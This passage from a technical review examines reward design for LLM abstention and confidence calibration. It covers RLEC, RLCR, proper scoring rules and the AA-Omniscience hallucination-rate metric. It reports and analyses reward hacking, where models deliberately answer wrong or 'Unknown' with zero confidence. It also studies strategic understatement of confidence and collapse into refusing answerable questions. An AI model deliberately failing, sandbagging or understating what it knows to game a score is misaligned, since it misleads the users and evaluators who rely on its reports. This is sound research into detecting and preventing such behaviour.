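To control this, He and colleagues multiply every reward at threshold *t* by (1 − *t*)ᵇ. The factor is positive and applies to all outcomes alike, so the best decision doesn't change. The rewards are unchanged when *b* is 0, but when *b* is 1, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and an error loses *t*, so the penalty never exceeds one point. During training, *b* rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the model faces large penalties early, when it has to learn to tell thresholds apart, and smaller ones later. They also use no threshold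 above 0.9 in training, which limits the original penalty to 9.

Setting *b* = 0 gives threshold *t* a weight of 1/(1 − *t*), as in the Brier-log hybrid, and *b* = 1 weights all thresholds evenly, as RLCR does. The schedule therefore puts more weight on high thresholds at the start and ends with even weights. Tan and colleagues' models lost accuracy under the hybrid, which suggested the opposite order, but those models stated a confidence, while RLEC's only answer or abstain.

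He and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge.

As the target *t* rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding, with a fixed penalty, or for correctness alone barely changed. So a model with four billion parameters has enough capacity to adapt to the target, although on average it still missed the highest target by nine points.

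The next table compares RLEC with RLCR. For RLCR, an outside program compared the stated confidence with *t*. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Any target that was met counts as zero. A right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one scores −*t*, and an abstention scores zero. All figures pool the questions from the eight benchmarks.

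| Model and training | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, correctness only | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B, correctness only | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

Neither method lost much accuracy. At the smaller size, RLEC came closer to the accuracy that users asked for, but RLCR earned a higher score. At the larger size, RLEC did better on both measures. It scored 0.188 to RLCR's 0.146 with each benchmark weighted equally, and nearly all of that lead came from two factual recall tests on which the RLCR model answered too often.

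The two methods made similar numbers of errors at the same coverage. Training on a stated target therefore seems to have helped the 30B model choose how many questions to answer, more than it helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What the repair did not fix

The results were much worse on SimpleQA-Verified. The smaller RLEC model could answer only 4.75% of the questions correctly, so it should have declined nearly all of them at almost every target. But its average shortfall was 0.381 out of a possible 0.45. Its score was −0.107 and the larger model's was −0.132, so both would have done better by never answering.

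OpenAI argues that a small model can more easily identify questions it can't answer, since one that can't read Māori can decline any question in Māori. RLEC's results suggest that this ability doesn't appear automatically. The training questions may partly explain those results, because they tested mathematical reasoning and reading from supplied paragraphs, while SimpleQA tests memory.

Other experiments by He and colleagues also complicate their diagnosis. When they put the standard deviation back into RLEC, the model again ignored the target, as their explanation predicts. But the model also failed to distinguish targets when they left the standard deviation out and kept *b* at 1 throughout. Preserving the size of the penalty therefore works only if the penalty is also large early in training.

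The model with *b* fixed at 1 still scored 0.198, compared with 0.167 for the model trained for correctness and 0.214 for full RLEC. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without the model learning to adapt to the target. Fixed values of 0 and 0.5 both scored 0.222, slightly above the rising schedule, which He and colleagues chose because it preserved more accuracy. They trained each version only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

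The best evidence that a stated target controls how often a model abstains comes from AIME problems, which the larger RLEC model attempted 1,024 times at each target. When He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01, the model's abstention rate rose steadily, even between 0.90 and 0.95, outside the training range. The RLCR model gave its confidence only in tenths, so an outside program filtering its answers by confidence would treat a user who wanted 82% the same as one who wanted 89%. Finer control is an advantage of stating the target, but neither model offers the 99.9% that the nurse needs.

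Stated targets can also remain useful as a model improves. Allowing longer responses raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 27.3% to 39.0% when it had to answer every question. In training, the version with longer responses also declined fewer mathematics questions at a target of 0.9. A user who asks for a certain reliability gets more answers from a stronger model without changing the request.

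### Giving the decision to a separate checker

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with training. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-14B to follow thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. None of their changes to the training produced consistent gains. Even the comparison with a version whose prompts gave different thresholds but whose reward always used 0.75 was inconclusive.

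This is only weak evidence against RLEC. Terven and colleagues trained on 504 questions, and their reward gave 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one from the start. That is RLEC's reward with *b* = 1, and the model that He and colleagues trained with that setting also failed to separate the targets.

Terven and colleagues did better when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. The selector learned from 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers, and the system showed an answer only if the selector's calibrated probability was above the requested threshold. They compared this with using the original model's own calibrated estimate of whether its answer was right.

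On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it improved on the model's own estimate but scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

With a selector, the user still states the cost of an error, but the answering model doesn't have to take it into account. The selector's probabilities have to be accurate around any threshold a user might choose, so the developer still has to calibrate the selector at every confidence level.

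### When nobody states a cost

Evaluators can choose penalties for errors fairly freely. Kalai and colleagues accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary or even random, because a test-taker who knows the rule can adapt to it. By contrast, a person who asks a chatbot a question has the real cost of an error in mind, if only vaguely, but almost never states it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. This implies that confident errors should carry a penalty above zero, but the Spec gives no figure. Someone still has to choose one, and the choice affects some users differently from others.

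The three users from the earlier example, who lose 0.5, 3 and 9 points for each error, earn a combined 860 points under a default penalty of 3 and 890 under a default of 9. Switching to the higher default gains the strictest user 300 points but loses the most relaxed user 210. If fewer than about three in ten users were the strictest type, and the rest were split evenly between the other two, the lower default would earn more overall.

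The organization that deploys a system is often in the best position to set the penalty for an error. A hospital can estimate the harm from a wrong dose and the cost of having a pharmacist check it. If a wrong dose is a thousand times as bad as a check, the penalty is 999. The hospital could put this penalty in the system's instructions so that nurses don't have to state it each time. It would then have to test whether the system responds properly to a penalty more than a hundred times as large as any in RLEC's training.

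Members of the public have no such organization to set the penalty for an error, and the developer's interests may differ from theirs. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has a reason to set the penalty low, while one that fears lawsuits has a reason to set it high. The model could instead infer the penalty from the question, since a mistake about a child's dose is more serious than one about a bakery's name. But if the model's estimate differs from the user's, the user again relies on a penalty she can't see.

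Even a stated penalty can be too crude, because a single value of *L* treats a dose that is wrong by 2% the same as one wrong by a factor of ten. In a long answer, one false claim may not make the rest useless, so Wu and colleagues also trained a model to mark the individual claims it was unsure of. The model left those claims in the answer, because removing a step from a mathematical solution can make the rest impossible to follow.

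When nobody can supply a cost, a system can still fall back on stating an accurate confidence and leaving the decision to the user.

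## Whether penalising confident errors rewards understated confidence

Falling back on a system's stated confidence works only if training gives the system a reason to state it accurately. Critics of one-sided targets argue that penalising confident errors encourages understatement instead, because the system learns that a lower number is always safer. Whether they are right depends on the penalty formula. Under some formulas, the system still scores best by reporting its actual confidence. Others lead it to lower every report by a predictable amount, and a few reward it for not answering or for answering wrongly on purpose.

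### Shading that a reader can undo

A developer who wants overclaiming to cost more might take the squared gap between confidence and outcome and multiply it by a factor *a* whenever the answer is wrong. If the system states *q* for an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + *a*(1 − *p*)*q*².

Its slope in *q* is −2*p*(1 − *q*) + 2*a*(1 − *p*)*q*, which is zero when

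*q* = *p* / (*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)).

When *a*, the weight on wrong answers, is 1, the best report is *p*, the true chance that the answer is right. When *a* is 4, the best report for an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right is 0.5. Of 100 such answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, but the 20 wrong answers count as 80, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. At this setting, the system should state 0.9 only when the true chance is about 0.973.

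So the critics are right about this loss, but the harm is limited. Dividing the formula for *q* by the one for 1 − *q* gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (1/*a*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The stated odds are the true odds divided by *a*, so a reader who knows *a* can multiply to recover the true odds. When *a* is 4, a stated confidence of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes odds of 4 to 1, or 0.8. Dividing by *a* keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change.

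| True chance | Best report, squared loss, *a* = 4 | Best report, absolute loss, *a* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | any value |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 |

The developer could also do the multiplication in software, before anyone sees the number. The squared loss then becomes a proper score for the corrected number, with a threshold weight of 2*a*²/(*a* − (*a* − 1)*t*)³. For *a* = 4, that weight is 0.5 near zero, about 2 at the middle and 32 near certainty. So an asymmetric squared loss, once its shading is corrected, is one of the top-heavy proper scores that supporters of the third view want.

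Without the correction, the reader needs to know *a* to recover the actual chance. If a new version of the system uses *a* = 2, it reports 0.67 when the chance is 0.8, and a reader who still multiplies the odds by four will conclude that the chance is 0.89.

### Shading that nobody can undo

If the penalty uses plain distances instead of squares, its expected value is *p*(1 − *q*) + *a*(1 − *p*)*q*. This is a straight line in *q*, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 1 when *p* is above *a*/(1 + *a*) and 0 when it is below.

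That cutoff is Chow's threshold for an error penalty of *a*. The loss reduces a confidence report to a decision to answer or abstain. The system claims certainty whether an answer has a 0.81 or a 0.99 chance of being correct, so readers can't tell the two apart. The loss is meant to discourage overclaiming, but it leads the system to claim certainty in some answers that have almost a one in five chance of being wrong.

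How much an asymmetric loss lowers reported confidence also depends on the target the system is trained to match. Pham and colleagues penalised overconfidence in their guardrail twice as heavily as underconfidence, but the target was the average probability the guardrail gave the correct label in other formats, not whether its answer was right. If the guardrail can predict that average exactly, its best report is the average itself, and the extra weight makes no difference. The weight lowers the best report only when the target varies unpredictably. If the average is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, the best report is 0.70 with equal weights and 0.65 with theirs. With right-or-wrong outcomes, the same two-to-one weighting would lower a report of 0.8 to 0.67.

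### A perfect score for claiming nothing

As *a* grows, the best confidence to state under the squared loss falls towards zero for every answer that isn't certain. At *a* = 1,000, it is 0.019 for an answer with a 0.95 chance of being correct. A measure that counts only overclaiming is the limiting case, and it gives a perfect score to a system that states zero confidence in everything.

On a real test, such a measure even ranks the silent system, which states zero throughout, above an honest one. If the accurate system in the thousand-question example takes the test once, some of its groups will by luck do slightly worse than their stated chance. That alone gives it an average overclaiming score of about 0.009, compared with exactly zero for the silent system.

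Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) formalised this problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chances gets the lowest expected penalty, or close to it, by reporting them. A measure that always gives zero is truthful but can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, so they also require soundness, which means that systematically wrong forecasts must receive a large penalty. A measure that penalises only overclaiming is neither truthful nor sound.

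More surprisingly, the usual two-sided measures aren't truthful either. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats every three days. Rain has a 50% chance on the first day, is impossible on the second and is certain on the third. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over many cycles, the share of rainy days among the 50% forecasts will differ a little from one half, and the measures penalise the forecaster for the difference.

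A dishonest forecaster can avoid the penalty by understating what she knows. If it rains on the first day, she says 50% for the second day as well, knowing that it will be dry. If the first day is dry, she is honest about the second and says 50% for the third, knowing that it will rain. Every cycle then has two 50% forecasts, exactly one of which is followed by rain, so her record is perfect.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, found that a forecaster can cheat more simply by replacing all its numbers with their average. Under every calibration measure known before theirs, this never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In the thousand-question example, chance alone gives the accurate system an expected ECE of about 0.018, against 0.009 for the system that reports 0.74 every time. Gaps this small matter little to someone reading a report,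 and they shrink as the test grows. But during training, an optimiser can exploit a small advantage over millions of examples.

Measures built around decisions can reward understatement more directly. U-Calibration, for example, scores a forecaster by the worst regret anyone could suffer by acting on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025) found in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that this gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate their uncertainty. They also proved that no measure can at once limit every user's regret, give a low error to someone who predicts 50% for fair coin flips, and be truthful in all cases.

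The conflict largely disappears if the true chances contain a little random noise. One measure proposed for that setting is step calibration error. For each cutoff, outcome minus forecast is summed over all the forecasts at or below the cutoff, and the error is the largest total in either direction. Averaging the measure over random subsets of the forecasts makes it approximately truthful, because a forecaster can't be sure which past errors a false report would cancel. Ignoring chance variation, the cautious system in the example scores 330 out of 1,000 and the boastful one 260, so this measure does penalise excessive caution.

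Hartline and colleagues made an exactly truthful calibration measure for a fixed batch of questions. It splits the answers into two bins at a random confidence level, squares the total gap between confidence and outcomes in each bin, adds the squares, and averages over all possible splits. The expected value of each square is the systematic gap squared plus the variance of the outcomes in that bin. Every answer falls into one bin or the other, so the two variances always add up to the same total. False reports can't reduce that total, so honest reports, which make the systematic gap zero, give the lowest expected error.

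On the thousand questions, the expected score is about 0.0001 for both the accurate and uninformative systems, 0.068 for the boastful one and 0.099 for the cautious one. The measure penalises understatement heavily, but here it doesn't distinguish the uninformative system from the accurate one.

Proper scores are truthful by definition, but Haghtalab and colleagues exclude them from good calibration measures because they penalise even a perfectly calibrated system whenever outcomes are uncertain. This is a problem for an auditor who wants a score of zero to mean "calibrated", but not for a developer who only needs the honest report to score best.

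### When a wrong answer pays more

A proper score can still go wrong in training if the developer adds it to the reward for correctness in the wrong proportion. RLCR subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome from a reward of 1 for a right answer. Suppose a developer cares more about calibration and subtracts twice the gap. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1),

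which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly zero. On any question that the model would probably get wrong, it does better to fail on purpose and admit it. With a general multiplier *k*, this happens below *p* = 1 − 1/*k*, so there is no such range when *k* is 1 or less.

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and tested Qwen2.5-3B for it. The table gives the model's accuracy after training with four rewards. The full log reward adds the unscaled log score to the point for a right answer, so deliberately answering wrong earns a higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is below about 0.65. The altered HotpotQA varies the difficulty by removing none, one or both of the relevant texts.

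| Questions | Correctness only | RLCR | Doubled Brier term | Full log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Altered HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Altered HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Altered HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
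| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On DeepMath, doubling the Brier term eliminated nearly all of the model's correct answers. On the altered HotpotQA, it eliminated about a sixth of the correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On BigMath, it had almost no effect, even on hard questions that the model usually got wrong.

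The incentive alone was therefore not enough. Accuracy fell on the two sets where the model trained for correctness got about 42% right overall, but not on the two where it got more than 65% right. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but a likely explanation is that a model learns the benefit of giving up only when most of its honest attempts lose points. The habit can then spread to questions worth attempting, which would explain the loss of easy DeepMath questions.

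By the end of training, some responses were simply "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. If a checker marks "Unknown" as wrong, these responses are perfectly calibrated. A model that stopped attempting answers would therefore score well on ECE and overclaiming, and only its accuracy would reveal the problem.

In these experiments, Tan and colleagues multiplied the log term by about 0.19, which meant the model could not increase its reward by failing deliberately, whatever confidence it stated. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained for correctness alone.

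They also describe how to create the loophole deliberately, so that a model gives up below a confidence the developer chooses. They subtract constants from the two rewards so that the honest expected reward is lowest at the chosen level. But if this is applied to RLCR with a chosen level of *b*, an honest attempt has an expected reward of (*p* − *b*)² and a deliberate failure gets *b*², so trying earns a higher expected reward only when *p* is above 2*b*. A developer who wants the model to give up below 0.4 would have to set the level at 0.2.

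### Collapse into silence

Training can also lead a model to abstain when answering would score better. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with an error penalty may never reach the policy given by Chow's rule.

With a penalty of 4 on the thousand questions, answering everything scores −300, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the safest group scores 300. A model that starts by answering everything can therefore raise its score quickly by abstaining more often on all kinds of questions. If it doesn't yet separate easy questions from hard ones well, learning to abstain on the hard ones also makes it less likely to answer the easy ones.

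Once the model has almost stopped answering, it is hard to train it to start again, even if answering would earn more reward. If *s* is its probability of answering a question, the training signal on that decision is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). This is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5, about 0.001 when *s* is 0.001, and zero when the model never answers.

Developers usually add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it does little to prevent this. Che and colleagues proved that the penalty's effect on the decision to answer contains the same factor, *s*(1 − *s*), as the reward signal, so the two fade together. The penalty is also small compared with what the model saves by abstaining. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, abstaining on everything produces a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.1. At a typical weight of 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.02 points per question,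 while abstaining saves about 0.26 points per question in the example above.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything lost points. The model's first word had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so they could read its probability of answering directly. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

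In a control run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000, which showed that this signal had caused the model to stop answering the easy questions.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as quickly, stayed almost silent for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, reaching a median of 1.0 but an average of only 0.65. Someone watching the average reward would have had little warning of the collapse, because that average rises towards zero as the model falls silent, which looks like progress.

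The evidence from Che and colleagues is limited because they built their question mixture to meet the conditions for collapse and did not test refusals in the model's own words. Their result also does not contradict the success of Wei and colleagues, whose model started with more right answers than wrong ones. Answering everything therefore earned points under Wei and colleagues' penalty of 1, so a necessary condition for collapse was missing.

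The theory fits Mohamadi and colleagues' medical models better, since they abstained on nearly every question under a penalty of 10. Only a forced-answer test like Che and colleagues' could show whether those models also abstained on questions they could have answered correctly. On MATH, the model with the same penalty still answered about two thirds of the problems, although answering all of them would have lost points, so low average accuracy doesn't always lead to collapse.

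### What the remedies can fix

Proper weighting removes the incentive to understate confidence, but it must cover every confidence level. Che and colleagues simulated a Brier score that gave no training signal below the decision threshold. This score was still proper, but not strictly proper. The learned confidence moved to the threshold, and decisions were never better and sometimes worse. This adds a practical argument to the theoretical one against scoring only claims above 90%.

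A proper score also doesn't reward a model for being right. When Tan and colleagues trained with the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four sets of questions. Adding a large enough reward for correct answers prevents this. RLCR's reward is exactly at the threshold, so its incentive to be right is 2*p*, where *p* is the model's chance of being right, and fades on questions the model is likely to get wrong. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. They used a weight of 2, which raises the incentive to 1 + 2*p*.

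Rewarding correct answers doesn't prevent collapse when models can abstain during training, since the collapsed models had earned a point for every right answer. Che and colleagues therefore make the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and apply the threshold only after training. On the mixture that had caused the 1.5B model to collapse, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The single 7B run ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

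Their advice conflicts with Mohamadi and colleagues' result on MATH, where the model trained to abstain gave many more correct answers than the one trained to state confidence when the penalty was high. Both can be right, because training the decision directly may be more efficient when the model can already separate easy questions from hard ones, and dangerous when it can't. Comparing the model's average accuracy with the threshold before training is an easy precaution. If accuracy is lower, answering everything loses points and collapse is possible.

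A coverage floor, which requires the system to answer a minimum share of questions, rules out total silence, but the right share is hard to choose. In the thousand-question example with a penalty of 9, the best policy answers 40% of questions and scores 200. A floor of 70% forces the system to answer the next group too, which lowers its score to −100. On an easier set where 95% of answers were worth giving, the same floor would let the system withhold worthwhile answers to a quarter of the questions.

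Developers can get a softer version by changing the reward for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward for stopping without an answer and uses the size of that reward to control how often the model abstains. This avoids setting a quota, but it also changes the threshold for answering. Another option is to reverse the KL penalty so that it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero. Che and colleagues show that this keeps the answer rate above a floor roughly proportional to the penalty's weight. In the example with a penalty of 4 and a weight of 0.01, a model with one answer rate for all questions would settle at about 3%. That preserves some signal but is little use to anyone asking a question.

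### Telling an artefact from a strategy

A system can understate its confidence because its training failed or because understating earns more reward. Evaluators should worry if the system has a higher estimate available and states a lower one only when the lower one scores better, because the understatement is then strategic.

A model that withholds what it knows isn't necessarily doing so strategically. Che and colleagues' model could answer the questions it declined, but declining earned less reward than answering would have, so it was a training artefact. The deliberate failures in Tan and colleagues' experiments did earn more reward, but they may still be a fixed habit which that reward produced and which doesn't depend on whether anyone is scoring the answers.

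With the doubled Brier term, accuracy on the altered HotpotQA fell most on hard questions, where failing earned the most reward, which fits selective failure. The Brier-log hybrid never rewards deliberate error, but it also reduced accuracy on DeepMath. There the model lost 38% of its right answers to easy questions and 30% of those to hard ones, which looks more like damaged training than selective failure.

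A proper experiment would vary the incentive by training copies of one model with the asymmetric squared loss, setting *a* to 1, 2 and 4. Researchers would state the value of *a* in each prompt and do several training runs at each value. If the model follows the incentive, its stated odds should be the true odds divided by *a*. If the shortfall in confidence doesn't change with *a*, the loss isn't causing it.

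Researchers could then change the prompt without further training, telling the model in one version that overclaiming and underclaiming are now penalised equally, and in another that nobody will score the answer. The understatement would persist if it were a learned habit but disappear if it were strategic, because the model would no longer have a reason for it. A separate estimate, such as the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, would show whether it had been more confident than it stated.

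A model might also fail to adjust because it can't apply the rule. Moon's check is to tell a model the probability that an answer is correct, state a threshold, and ask whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that fails even then isn't applying the rule, whatever it knows about the question. Moon also looks for questions that a model declines at one threshold but answers at a stricter one. A model with fixed estimates and a consistent policy wouldn't do that, so such reversals suggest noise or an effect of the prompt's wording.

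## How benchmarks treat a model that rarely commits itself

Developers compete on public benchmarks, so a leaderboard that rewards declining to answer can encourage understatement, just as a one-sided loss does. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, shows how this can happen. It gives each model three scores, each of which treats a refusal differently.

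### Three scores from one set of answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Software wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and the team tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard. The models have to answer from memory. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in those four classes, the scores are

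accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being correct is above 50%. The instructions warn about wrong answers but don't state this threshold, so a model may abstain too often and lose points. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions.

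A model that declines every question scores 0 on both the hallucination rate and the net score. Zero is the best possible hallucination rate and the middle of the net score's range of −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. They acknowledged this problem with the net score but thought it would be rare in practice, since the model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42% of them and the next lowest attempted 65%.

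The accurate system in the thousand-question example shows how much the three scores depend on where a system sets its bar.

| Groups answered | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% | none given |
| 0.95 | 38% | 36 | 3.2% | 5% |
| 0.95 and 0.8 | 62% | 54 | 21.1% | 11.4% |
| 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 | 72% | 54 | 64.3% | 20% |
| All four | 74% | 48 | 100% | 26% |

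The system has the same knowledge in every row and is equally good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its hallucination rate ranges from 0% to 100%. Any system that answers every question and makes at least one mistake has a rate of 100%, even if it gets 95 out of 100 right. A system that gets none right, gets five wrong and declines the other 95 has a rate of 5%.

The formula even raises a model's hallucination rate when the model correctly answers a question it used to decline, because *a* falls and *i* stays the same.

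### Who had the lowest hallucination rate

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The runner-up was at 12%. MiniCPM5-1B has one billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone. A user on its discussion page asked how it could be beating the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and called it almost the ideal engine for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB, which developed the model, replied that a small model can get such a low rate by frequently refusing to answer. It advised reading the hallucination rate together with the answer rate and accuracy, and had left the hallucination rate out of its publicity.

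MiniCPM5-1B's caution was justified, because it was wrong more often than right on the few questions it answered. When the model came out in May, Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported a net score of −1 and noted that the model declined the vast majority of questions. Its hallucination rate of 1% means that it got about 1% of the questions wrong, and the negative net score means that it got even fewer right.

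The same arithmetic works for other models. The next table gives each model's share of wrong answers, calculated from its accuracy and either its hallucination rate or its net score. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | under 1% | about 1% | 1% | −1 | over half |
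| LFM3-1.7B | 7.1% | 6.6% | 7% | 0.5 | 48% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | 26% |

(The question sets differ. The LFM3 figures are for the questions that Artificial Analysis had made public, and those for Fable 5.2 are for a revised version of the test.)

The three small models have the lowest hallucination rates but are by far the least trustworthy when they answer. The figures for LFM3-1.7B come from its maker, Liquid AI, whose *Introducing LFM3* (2026) lists the model's "non-hallucination" as 92.93%. Nearly half of the model's answers are wrong, though a buyer could easily take this figure to mean that 93% are sound. Jackson and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2025 when they put Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with "higher reliability". Its accuracy was 16% and its hallucination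 rate 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones.

A model that knows very little should refuse most of a hard test, and models of MiniCPM5-1B's size that guess have net scores between −70 and −89. In Liquid AI's comparison, Qwen3.5-9B got 13% of the questions right to LFM3's 7%, but it got 41% wrong. It is the better choice only for someone who considers an error less than a fifth as bad as a right answer is good. The abstaining model is also easier to combine with a search tool, because the questions it declines can be passed to the tool. Artificial Analysis (2026) described MiniCPM5-2B's score fairly by attributing it to abstention and reporting the model's 29% attempt rate alongside it.

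In December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. This is a sharp change for Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro had topped the benchmark a year earlier with a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The Gemini 4 models' low rates may partly reflect unanswered questions. Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy, and versions of it took the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64, so neither Gemini 4 model can have scored higher than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 64 or less means an accuracy of at most about 66%. Each Gemini 4 model must therefore have declined, or only partly answered, at least about a third of the questions.

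A model can have a low hallucination rate at any level of accuracy. With an error penalty of 3 instead of 1, Fable 5.2's score would be about 43. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would score higher than that if it got about half of the questions right, but lower if it got 40% right. So someone who wants to penalize errors heavily can't choose between Gemini and Claude by their hallucination rates, however large the gap.

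### What version 1.1 changed

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test on 27 October. The company removed questions that it had made public or that most models now answered correctly. It also added new questions and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result, so a figure from September can't be compared with one from December. MiniCPM5-1B is no longer among the three models with the lowest rates. It would have the lowest if it still declined to answer nearly every question, so the company has probably not retested it.

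The definition of the hallucination rate did not change, but the rate now counts toward a more prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall Intelligence Index, and AA-Omniscience contributes 15 of its 100 points, ten for accuracy and five for non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. A model that declines every question gets the full five points for non-hallucination. A model that answers every question must get half of them right to match that score, because it can earn points only for accuracy.

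Near the top of the table, this combination can make a right answer lower the score. Suppose a model gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, roughly as Fable 5.2 does. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57.1%. If it then correctly answers another 1% of the questions that it used to decline, the gain in accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index, but the hallucination rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, which subtracts 0.14. The model loses 0.04 points overall despite making no new mistakes. The loss is tiny, and no developer is likely to train a model to exploit it, but the net score would still be a better measure because it always rises when a refusal becomes a right answer.

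### Holding coverage or risk fixed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trace the problem to how each score values an abstention. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and the net score puts it halfway between. They define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly. This keeps the denominator fixed, but the rate still falls if a model withholds answers at random.

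In one example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first hallucinates on only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but the second has higher accuracy, 72% against 4.95%. Neither measure shows which model is better at deciding when to answer, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

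Their remedy is to compare error rates at the same coverage. Only one of the two systems needs a confidence threshold that an evaluator can move. At a coverage of *k*, the error rate is

*r*₀/*k* − *G* − *D* × (1 − *k*)/*k*,

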